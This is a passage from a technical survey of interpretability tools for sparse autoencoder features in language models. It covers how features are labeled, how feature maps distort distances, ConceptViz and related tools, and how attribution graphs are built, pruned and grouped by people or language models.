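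Kim and colleagues compared these judgements with a simple rule based on scores. On a reference set of 233 features, the rule identified only 10% of the noisy ones and passed 58% of them as well explained. The researchers identified 67% to 87% of the noisy ones. This is good evidence against using scores alone to approve labels, although the reference answers came from one of the tool's designers, who had help from a language model and used the same on-screen evidence.

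People's results were less impressive across all five categories. On a measure that weights the categories equally and has a maximum of 1, the individual researchers scored 0.37 to 0.41 and the rule scored 0.36. The software that extended the researchers' judgements lowered their scores. Labels they assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those from the software scored 0.23 to 0.29. A tool that extends a few human judgements to thousands of features should therefore mark clearly which features a person has looked at.

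One of the failures can't be seen on a single feature's page. Feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 only on "state". Each label matched its own examples. One of the researchers had to read the two sets of examples side by side to notice that the first feature seemed to cover every word with that prefix except "state". An analyst using the first feature to find such words would miss one of the most common. Neuronpedia's pages list the features with the most similar directions, but to find such gaps, analysts have to open those features' pages and compare the examples themselves.

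The test also gives slight evidence that labels can anchor people. One researcher read the grouped phrases before the examples. For one feature the phrase was "missing", so the researcher searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. The researcher later looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two researchers formed their own idea from the examples first and didn't reverse any verdicts this way.

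With one person and three features, this could easily be chance. But it fits experiments in which people judged apartments or mammograms better when they committed to an answer before seeing the software's. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the evidence before the labels, the reverse of the usual order. A designer could keep the label at the top for people skimming many features and hide it when someone opens a page to check whether the label is right. One of the researchers also wanted a test box, because a fixed set of examples could not settle some questions.

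### Describing a feature by its weights

Labels based on examples describe when a feature is active, but may leave out what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) propose reading more of the description from the weights, the fixed numbers that the SAE and the model learned in training. Reading the weights requires no example texts, so there is no need to choose examples or a text collection.

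Their method uses the output scores $s_i$ and adds a matching list for the input. A model has a matrix $E$ that turns each token into its initial activations. Multiplying it by the encoder weights $w_i$, the numbers that determine when feature $i$ is active, gives a score for how strongly each token tends to switch the feature on:

$$r_i = E\,w_i$$

For each feature, Liu and Deng checked whether the ten tokens it promotes most were similar in spelling and meaning, and whether a few tokens stood out from the rest. In two sizes of Gemma 2, only about a quarter of the features passed every test. One that passed promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The exact share depends on the thresholds the researchers chose, and a feature that fails may still have a meaning that no short list of words captures.

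Which list is informative depends on the model and the layer. In Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, almost no features in the earliest layers had coherent output words, but many had coherent input words. By the last layer, more than half had coherent output words, and almost none had coherent input words. A page that always shows output words will therefore show mostly incoherent words for early features in Llama, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the features are meaningless. Showing both lists, or hiding one that fails the tests, would be an easy improvement.

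Other features seem to direct attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Such a feature can change which information the model uses at one token, or make the model more likely to use that token later. It may have a specific function without corresponding to any word or topic, so a label like "legal documents" would describe where the feature appears but not what it does.

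Liu and Deng checked these descriptions by setting features to zero. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with coherent output words changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature without them. Removing features that the weights had marked as important for attention typically disturbed attention at least nine times as much as removing comparison features. These results are strong, but they come from testing each feature on the text that activated it most. It is still unclear whether the descriptions hold equally well in the middle of a feature's activation range.

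## Maps of thousands or millions of features

An analyst has to pick a feature before a feature page is useful, and a large SAE has too many features for anyone to read all the labels. Several research groups have therefore built maps on which each feature is a dot and related features should lie close together. The analyst scans the whole map, zooms in on a promising region and opens the pages of the features there.

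Features have no inherent positions on a flat map, so software has to calculate them. Every such map misrepresents some of the relationships between features. Its usefulness depends on which relationships it preserves and how analysts interpret it.

### How a feature gets its position

The software first needs a list of numbers for each feature. The obvious choice is the feature's direction inside the model, which in a small version of Gemma 2 consists of 2,304 numbers. Many maps use the feature's label instead. An embedding model, which is a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converts each label into such a list. A common measure of how alike two lists $a$ and $b$ are is their cosine similarity:

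$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles to each other.

An algorithm then reduces each list to two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps as much of the overall variation as a flat projection can. UMAP, the usual choice for feature maps, links each feature to the ones most similar to it, for example the nearest 15, and arranges the dots so that linked features stay close. An older method, t-SNE, also aims to keep similar features close together.

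A map of labels groups features with similar descriptions, but the features themselves may be less similar. The Neuronpedia feature with two labels would appear among punctuation features if the map used "Quotation marks", and among programming features if it used the other label. In the DECODE test, labels explained only about half of the features well, so the positions of the other half would mean little on a map of those labels.

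### Why the distances cannot all be right

Suppose four features are all equally different from each other. Three of them fit on a flat map as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the fourth can't be placed at that same distance from all three. The best compromise is a square. If its sides are 1 unit long, its diagonals are 1.41, so two of the six pairs look 41% further apart than the others. In three dimensions, all four fit as the corners of a pyramid with four equilateral faces, and each extra dimension makes room for one more point.

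Nearly equal distances are normal in thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Real features are not random, and some are much closer than that, but most pairs are largely unrelated. If 16,384 features were all equally far apart, a flat map that kept every two dots at least one unit apart would have to be about 130 units across, so some pairs would look about 130 times as different as others.

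Algorithms that ignore distances and try to preserve only which points are neighbours often fail too. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no map with a fixed number of dimensions can keep all neighbours near and all other points far. For a typical network of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

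The mathematics of t-SNE shows what a map can hide even when it works as intended. Let $d_{ij}$ be the original distance between points $i$ and $j$. The algorithm turns the distances from $i$ into shares that add up to 1, with the largest shares for the closest points:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then calculates shares in a similar way from the positions on the map, and moves the dots to make the two sets of shares match as closely as it can.

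Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE map, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Take two clusters in which points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart across clusters. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, which gives distances of 10 and about 10.4. t-SNE produces the same maps for both datasets, even though the clusters are obvious in the first, while in the second a point is only 4% further from points in the other cluster than from points in its own.

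*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that nobody can infer the strength of clusters from a t-SNE map. The researchers also found that changing the distances between 200 equally distant points by no more than about 1% produced strikingly different maps. A t-SNE map cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster.

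These results are less damaging than they may sound, because the researchers constructed the misleading datasets deliberately and adding a constant leaves the order of each point's neighbours unchanged. Earlier work had proved that t-SNE shows clusters that are clearly separate in the data, but readers cannot safely infer a gap in the data from a gap on the map. The proofs cover only t-SNE, but UMAP has a similar weakness. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that both methods often distort the distances between clusters. It shows two alternatives, densMAP and UMATO, that preserve distances better, though no method can avoid the problem of the four points.

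### What people read into nearness

Distorted maps can mislead readers who don't know which parts to ignore, and scientists often don't know. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed published research and found that researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances.

Experiments with simpler displays suggest why. In *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations* (2003), Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues showed 44 students clouds of dots and told them that each dot was a document. Three dots were labeled A, 1 and 2. The students rated whether A was more similar to 1 or to 2, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 1 (A is much more similar to 1) to 9 (much more similar to 2). Nobody told them how to judge similarity.

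Most students treated nearby dots as similar. In a second experiment with 48 new students, the researchers varied how much further A was from 2 than from 1. When the distances were equal, the average rating was 4.9, almost exactly neutral. It moved in favour of the closer document as the difference grew, to 4.4 at 1.5 times the distance, 3.7 at 2 times and 3.3 at 2.5 times. At three times the distance it was 3.4, so beyond some point extra distance made no difference.

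Visible clusters affected students' similarity ratings more than distance did. In one display, document A was much closer to document 1 but in the same cluster of dots as document 2. Students rated A as more similar to document 2, with an average rating of 6.4. Dots that seemed to form a line had a similar effect if at least three others lay between the two documents. Direction also mattered, because vertical gaps look longer than horizontal ones of the same length. Students' ratings followed distance more closely on a larger screen, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.52 on a smaller one.

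The experiments measured what people assume, not how often a map misleads them, because the students saw only dots and there were no right answers. An analyst who can read the labels has evidence the students lacked. A later paper from the same line of research, *The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008), concluded that the link between distance and similarity is less obvious to viewers than designers commonly assume.

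Still, the finding about clusters is worrying for feature maps, because t-SNE can exaggerate the strength of a cluster, and these students trusted visible clusters even when distance suggested the opposite. Some feature maps give each cluster its own colour, which probably makes the clusters look even stronger.

### ConceptViz

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) includes a map in a longer procedure that begins with a concept and ends with a test. It uses SAEs for all 26 layers of a small Gemma 2 model. Each SAE has 16,384 features, for a total of about 426,000, and the features have labels that a language model wrote for Neuronpedia.

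In one demonstration, a user typed "plant". The word is ambiguous, so another language model suggested a fuller query about plants, cultivation and agriculture. The tool converted the query and every label into lists of 3,072 numbers and compared them by cosine similarity.

The user then had to choose a layer. The tool counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best-matching features come from each layer, ranks the layers on each count, and averages the three ranks. Using three counts favours layers that have both a few very close matches and many looser ones. The matches for "plant" were concentrated in the early layers, and the user chose the fourth layer.

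ConceptViz then showed a map of that layer, in which UMAP had arranged the features by label. A red pin marked the query's position, and matching features were blue. Drawing a dot for every feature would cause heavy overlap, which gets worse with larger SAEs. A million dots on an ordinary high-definition screen would have about two pixels each. ConceptViz therefore uses hexagonal binning, which divides the plane into hexagons and draws one hexagon for all the features inside it.

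Clustering reduces the clutter further. The tool sorts the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters and switches between these levels as the user zooms. Small clusters have colours close to that of the large cluster they belong to, so the user doesn't lose track. Each cluster shows the five words that best distinguish its labels. The score for a word $t$ in cluster $c$ is

$$\text{score}(t,c) = \frac{f_{t,c}}{\sum_{t'} f_{t',c}} \times \log \frac{|C|}{|\{c' \in C : t \in c'\}|}$$

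where $f_{t,c}$ is how often the word occurs in the cluster's labels and $|C|$ is the number of clusters. Suppose there are 30 clusters. If "soil" makes up 2% of the words in one cluster and occurs in only three clusters, its score there is $0.02 \times \log 10$, or about 0.05. A filler word such as "references" might make up 5% of the words, but if it occurs in all 30 clusters its score is zero.

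Both techniques make a crowded map readable but hide exceptions. A hexagon with forty features about food and one about poisoning would look like any other part of the food region, and five keywords would not reveal the poisoning feature, which an analyst looking for a rare problem may need to find.

In a cluster about the environment, the user found feature 983, whose label mentions plants and plant-related topics. Its detail view ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and, separately, by how closely they match the label. The texts worth reading rank high on one list and low on the other. One of them strongly activated the feature but had little to do with the label, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature seemed to respond mainly to the word "plant" rather than to the topic.

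The last step was steering, which means changing a feature's strength while the model is writing. The tool adds the feature's direction $d_i$ to the model's activations $x$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ that the user chooses:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The user asked the model to continue a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. The model concentrated on plants when the feature was strengthened, and on the surroundings and emotions when it was suppressed. This is evidence that the feature affects the output, but a continuation about a garden is likely to mention plants anyway. A sentence about a factory would have been a better test of whether the feature represents the botanical meaning or just the word.

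A second demonstration made more use of the map. A user studying a feature for superheroes found a nearby feature that was active for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong, and concluded that the two features had different roles. Some other features that were active on superhero names lay in clusters with keywords such as "medical" and "technical", so the user judged them irrelevant. The user opened one and found that it did respond to a jumble of unrelated texts. But relying on the keywords is risky, because a relevant feature with a wrong label would also lie in the wrong cluster, and an analyst who trusted the keywords would never open it.

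### What the ConceptViz study measured

Twelve computer science students who had taken part in language-model research tried the tool. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept they chose. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, and the map received 4.50. Participants liked being able to move from an overview to a single feature. One complained that relevant and irrelevant features were too close together on the map and suggested that the layout take the query into account. The same person noted that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful.

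Li and colleagues reported no accuracy or completion times for the search task and did not compare ConceptViz with another tool. The study therefore shows that students found ConceptViz pleasant and easy to use, but not that it helped them find better features or work faster. High ratings are weak evidence of performance, as the experiments on naval icons and on AI advice about meals showed. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that all the participants already knew about SAEs and that the guided task was simpler than real research.

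### A curated list and a graph

ConceptViz places every feature of a layer on the map. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this may not be worthwhile, because many features are of low quality or respond to several unrelated concepts. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts and shows only the features whose labels match one of them, which by default means a cosine similarity above 0.5. Their two lists contain 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and 1,683 academic subjects.

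Beside a UMAP map, the tool draws a graph that keeps some of the relationships the map distorts. The method, called ball mapper, works in the original high-dimensional space:

1. Choose a radius, and select features as centres until every feature is within that radius of at least one centre.
2. Draw one node for each centre, standing for all the features within its radius.
3. Connect two nodes if they have a feature in common.

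To limit clutter, the software shrinks the radius until no node contains more than a set number of features, which is five by default.

A link in this graph reliably means that two groups overlap in the original space. The length of a link means much less, because the software still has to arrange the nodes on a flat screen. One node contained three features about music albums. Two of them were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP had misrepresented how close they were. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which connected food with animals.

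The two displays can also lead to different conclusions. In the middle layers of a Gemma 2 model, the UMAP map of everyday concepts showed two major clusters, while the graph showed many smaller ones. Yan and colleagues read the sequence of maps as a sign that the model moves from general representations to specialised ones and then combines them. Given how t-SNE and UMAP treat clusters, that interpretation needs to be checked against the original distances. The graph can also mislead, because its groups depend on the radius.

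Yan and colleagues demonstrated the tool on their own examples and reported no test with other people. The curated list reduces clutter when analysts know which concepts matter, but they can't use it to discover anything that isn't on the list.

### From coarse clusters to fine ones

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool meant to make it easier to find families of concepts and rare features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that searching and ranking depend on the questions an analyst already has and give little help with finding these. Concept Explorer applies progressive disclosure to a map, first showing a small set of representative features, called landmarks, and then displaying the features around a landmark when the user selects it.

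The software chooses the landmarks by linking similar labels and simulating random walks along the links. The features that the walks visit most often become the landmarks of the next, coarser level. More random walks determine which features belong to each landmark's region. Larger circles on the map represent larger regions, so a small circle may indicate something specialised.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler applied the tool to 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open language model. One landmark for markers and symbols had a region of 20 features. At the finer level, these separated into programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators. In a punctuation cluster, they found a rare feature for dashes and list markers that they say a coarser view could easily miss.

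Some of this structure may come from the labels. The researchers generated them by showing a language model example texts in which double angle brackets marked the active token. Several labels describe text inside double angle brackets, as if the brackets had been in the original. Features with this mistake in their labels would tend to be near each other, even if they had nothing else in common. An analyst who saw only the cluster could mistake it for something the model had learned.

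The tool also treats dots far from any dense group as candidates for rare concepts. If UMAP handles outliers as badly as t-SNE does, some of the most unusual features could be inside a cluster and be missed. An isolated dot may also just have an unusually worded label. Only the researchers tested the tool, and they report just this demonstration.

### A ranked table instead of a map

SAEfarer, the tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), does not use a map. It is for models that sort texts into categories, where a natural way to rank features is by their association with the model's mistakes.

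Their main example is a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The SAE has 6,144 features. For each feature, the tool takes all the articles on which it is active and compares the model's answers with the correct ones. If a user wants to know why the model mistakes technology articles for business, the score for a feature is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{active articles about technology that the model calls business}}{\text{all active articles}}$$

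A feature that is active on 200 articles, 30 of which have this error, scores 15%. The user can also rank features by all errors combined, or by correct answers for one category.

A feature that is active on only two articles, both misclassified, would score 100% and go to the top of the table, although two articles are too few to establish a pattern. The table shows how often each feature is active and lets users filter the rows, but they have to remember to do so. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the score also ignores how strongly the feature is active, and that a high score does not establish that the feature caused the errors.

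Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability tried the tool. After some training, each student explored the news model for 30 minutes. They gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". As with ConceptViz, nobody measured whether the students reached correct conclusions.

The interviews are more informative than the score. The students found the rankings helpful and clear, but they wanted to do things a ranked table doesn't support. Three wanted to search for features by the words that activate them, and three were interested in groups of features that are active together. They also wanted to read whole articles, because some features had high error rates on articles where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, and the students couldn't tell from a short extract whether the model or the supposedly correct answer was wrong.

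### When to use a map

None of the four teams compared a map with a list or a search box on the same task, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect.

Searching is probably better than browsing a map when the analyst already knows the concept. Both ConceptViz demonstrations began with a typed query, and a list of the best matches would very likely have included the plant feature, since its label contains the word. A list is also better for finding a feature's closest relatives, because software can rank them by their original distances, which a map distorts. A list of features similar to the superhero feature might have led to its neighbour just as quickly. For errors of a known kind, a ranking like SAEfarer's shows the analyst which features are worth opening.

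A map is most useful when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by a developer of UMAP, argues for maps as tools for exploration. The reviewers found clusters of retracted papers in maps of scientific abstracts, and say that maps can also expose duplicated samples and wrong labels. A map could also reveal faults like the angle-bracket labels from SmolLM2, which nobody would have thought to search for but which might form a visible group.

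De Bodt and colleagues recommend treating a pattern seen in a map as a hypothesis and testing it by other means, because a visual impression can be hard to dismiss even when it is wrong. An interface can make the first check easy. When a user clicks on a dot, SAE Semantic Explorer highlights its three nearest features, which would expose a false neighbour if the tool ranks them by their distances before projection. A map could also display the average original distance within and between two clusters when a user selects them. For the two datasets that produce identical t-SNE maps, the averages would be 1 within clusters and 3 between them in one dataset, and 10 and 10.4 in the other.

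## Attribution graphs of a single model answer

An attribution graph is a network diagram of the features that led to one model output and their influence on each other. A feature map doesn't include this information, since it only shows which features have similar labels or directions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version of the graph that most later work builds on, along with an interactive display for reading it.

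In one example, they gave a small research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model probably had to work out the acronym from the words.

### From the prompt to the diagram

SAE features describe the activations at one point in a model, but a graph also has to show how earlier features produce later ones. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLPs using a small number of active features.

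When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors so the output matches the original exactly. They also hold attention fixed at the pattern the model used on that prompt.

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the candidate output tokens. A feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

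$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines how active it is. Unlike Shapley values, these scores need no averaging over orderings, because contributions simply add up once attention is fixed.

In the finished diagram, the prompt is at the bottom and "DAG" is at the top. Three paths lead up from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for an acronym starting with D. These activate a "say DAG" feature, which promotes the output. Other features are active because the prompt ends inside an acronym, after the N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers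 suspect that it mainly affects attention, which the graph does not explain.

### The interactive view

That tidy diagram takes work to make because about a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. After software removes the least important ones, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The interactive view handles this with progressive disclosure. Nodes appear above the token they belong to, with later layers higher up. Hovering over or clicking a node shows more detail, such as texts on which the feature is active and the words it promotes. Analysts can trace a path from node to node and collect interesting nodes in a smaller graph, where they can group and name them.

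Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and changed the layout slightly. They set each node's height by the length of the longest path to it from the prompt, so every edge still points upwards. They also merged all the errors on a token into one node.

The graphs' developers considered the raw graph data not particularly useful on its own and the interface one of their most important contributions. They estimate that an experienced analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Newcomers would presumably take longer. But the graphs gave the developers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. All of these assessments are the developers' own impressions.

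Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the tools, with a graph explorer on Neuronpedia. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the method. They point out that each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Pruning by influence

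Software selects what to remove from the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output. The estimate includes every path from the node to the output, not just the direct edge, because a feature can affect the output mainly through other features.

First, the software replaces each edge weight with its absolute value, so that suppressing a feature counts as much as promoting it. It then scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

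$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose 60% of the input to the output "DAG" comes from the "say DAG" feature and 40% directly from a "Digital" feature, which also provides half of the input to "say DAG". The influence of "Digital" is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, although its direct edge is only 0.4.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this measure by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the effect on the output better than the direct edge did, and both did better than activation. The graph's estimates of one feature's effect on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Influence is therefore a reasonable basis for pruning, although it will be inaccurate for some nodes.

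The software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total, 80% by default. It then does the same for the edges between them, with a threshold of 98%. Suppose five nodes have shares of 50%, 25%, 10%, 8% and 7%. The first two add up to 75% and the third brings the total to 85%, so the software keeps those three and drops the last two.

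The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so in this example it would drop the third node. With hundreds of nodes, keeping or dropping the node that crosses the threshold makes a negligible difference.

The threshold matters much more. For another acronym, the researchers pruned one graph at four levels. Their completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

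| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 80% to 95% more than quadruples the number of nodes. The researchers call their default an arbitrary compromise between preserving important paths and keeping the graph readable.

Graphs of other models can stay large even at 80%. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features in FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. FLUX.1 processes the image and the text in separate streams, and each graph explains the activation of one feature in one stream. After pruning, the median graph had 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges for image features, and 493 nodes and about 61,000 edges for text features. These counts treat the same feature at different positions as one node. Without this merging, the median graph for an image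 feature had more than 10,000 nodes. Even the researchers who built the graphs inspected only 50 to 100 of the remaining nodes in each of about 150 graphs.

### What the graph leaves out

Pruning can remove a concept that matters because the concept is spread over several features. Suppose the two dropped nodes, with shares of 8% and 7%, both respond to the same idea. Their combined share of 15% is larger than that of the third node, which stayed in the graph at 10%, but the analyst sees neither. Concepts do get split like this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Grouping similar features before pruning would reduce the risk, but pruning usually comes first.

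Pruning by a single ranking can also remove most of one part of the model. Mazur and colleagues prune the image and text features separately, because a shared threshold could drop all the features of one stream in some layers. Merging positions can leave an edge close to zero for a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another. Mazur and colleagues record where each feature was active, but this doesn't restore the cancelled contributions.

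Some omissions occur at any threshold. When asked in which year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose answer B, 1945. The graph showed features for the token after "(B)" promoting the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features. For example, a model may answer a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, but the graph would not show those features.

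The transcoder's errors also leave gaps in the graph. On a scrambled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. In the image model, features accounted for about half of the input to a typical image feature, and errors for roughly 30%. An interface could show these shares beside each node, along with the share lost to pruning, so analysts know when a path ends because evidence is missing.

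These gaps matter most when the analyst is looking for something dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method is quite likely to miss safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

### Grouping nodes by hand

The diagram for "DAG" has far fewer boxes than the pruned graph has nodes, because each box is a supernode, a group of nodes that an analyst treats as one. For example, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers grouped them because only the word's initial D matters for the acronym and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes.

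The grouping depends on the question. An analyst who wanted to know whether the model had represented what the organization does might put "Digital" and "Analytics" together as technology words. That grouping would be useless for studying the acronym because it merges the paths for D and A.

Analysts can also disagree about which features belong in a group. In a graph of a model's answer about which sport Michael Jordan played, the researchers included a feature in the Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They reasoned that only its response to the name mattered on that prompt. Another analyst could reasonably have left it out as too unspecific and drawn a slightly different diagram.

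Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features is somewhat subjective. They tried grouping them automatically by their directions or their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. It would be useful to know how often two analysts working separately on the same graph produce the same groups, since a finished diagram looks equally convincing whether or not they would agree.

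Fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). At that rate, one person working full-time would need between six months and a year to annotate 1,000 graphs.

### Grouping by probe prompts

One way to automate the work is to test each feature on new sentences. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Lindsey and colleagues had made popular. Reaching the answer, Austin, requires first identifying the state as Texas. A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five similar sentences about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software then records where each feature is most active in each sentence.

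Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles based on this record. A feature can respond to one word, to a family of related words, or to a relationship, or it can promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

One feature shows why the extra sentences help. On the original prompt, it was most active on "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. On the extra sentences, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so the rules classified it as a feature that promotes "capital".

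For the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A human annotation of the same prompt on Neuronpedia puts 21 features into five supernodes. The automatic grouping had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the human annotation, but it used about twenty times as many features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. They took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and its cities, and amplified those for Dallas, Texas, and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. Random features never changed it to Austin, and features chosen by influence alone did so for at most 6 states. The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to matter, so the person's 21 features did about as well as the much larger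 automatic set. The automatic method supplied the features to suppress in both cases, so the comparison isn't entirely between human and machine.

The method also worked on other topics, though less reliably on some. Swaps succeeded for 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of pairs of book characters, but for only 42% of pairs of products and their companies' founders, and 19% of pairs of paintings and their painters' first names. Random features succeeded in less than 8% of cases on every topic. A first attempt would succeed less often, because the researchers tried several combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked and counted the best result. They did the same for the random features, so the comparison is fair.

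### Annotation by a language model

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method, giving a language model a description of every feature and asking it to group them. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five example texts and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then receives the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the likely answers, and proposes named groups. Next, it assigns the remaining features in batches of 50. Finally, it merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

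Two tests compared feature groups made by GPT-5 mini with groups from 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the first, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for groups GPT-5 mini made from the top 50 features, and 93% for groups GPT-5 mini made from the whole graph. In the second, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a feature in the group. It scored 82% for both the human groups and those from the top 50 features.

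The first test probably favours GPT-5 mini. The model grouped features by their written descriptions, and the test scores groups by how recognisable their members are from such descriptions. A person may group two features because they do the same job in the graph, even if their descriptions differ. The test also took its wrong options from the ungrouped features. People had grouped only about 34 features per graph, compared with about 208 for GPT-5 mini, so many related features were left over as plausible wrong answers. The second test depends less on the descriptions, and people and GPT-5 mini did about equally well on it.

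On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, where an intermediate state or country should appear, the method produced a group for it 97 times. In two of the other cases it overlooked suitable features, and in one the pruned graph contained none. Because GPT-5 mini sees the prompt, it might infer that Texas should appear and create a group from weak evidence. But suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so most of the groups can't have been just guesses.

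Finally, Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia extracts. GPT-5.4, another language model, rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers read the top 10 and found two interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and a longer continuation named the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but it may simply have recognised "North Fork" as a typical river name.

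At about five cents per graph, annotating all 1,000 would have cost around $50. That makes it possible to search for unexpected behaviour on a scale no team could manage by hand. But nobody knows how many of the 990 graphs the researchers didn't read were interesting. Reading a random sample of those would be an easy way to estimate the number.

### Checking a machine's groups

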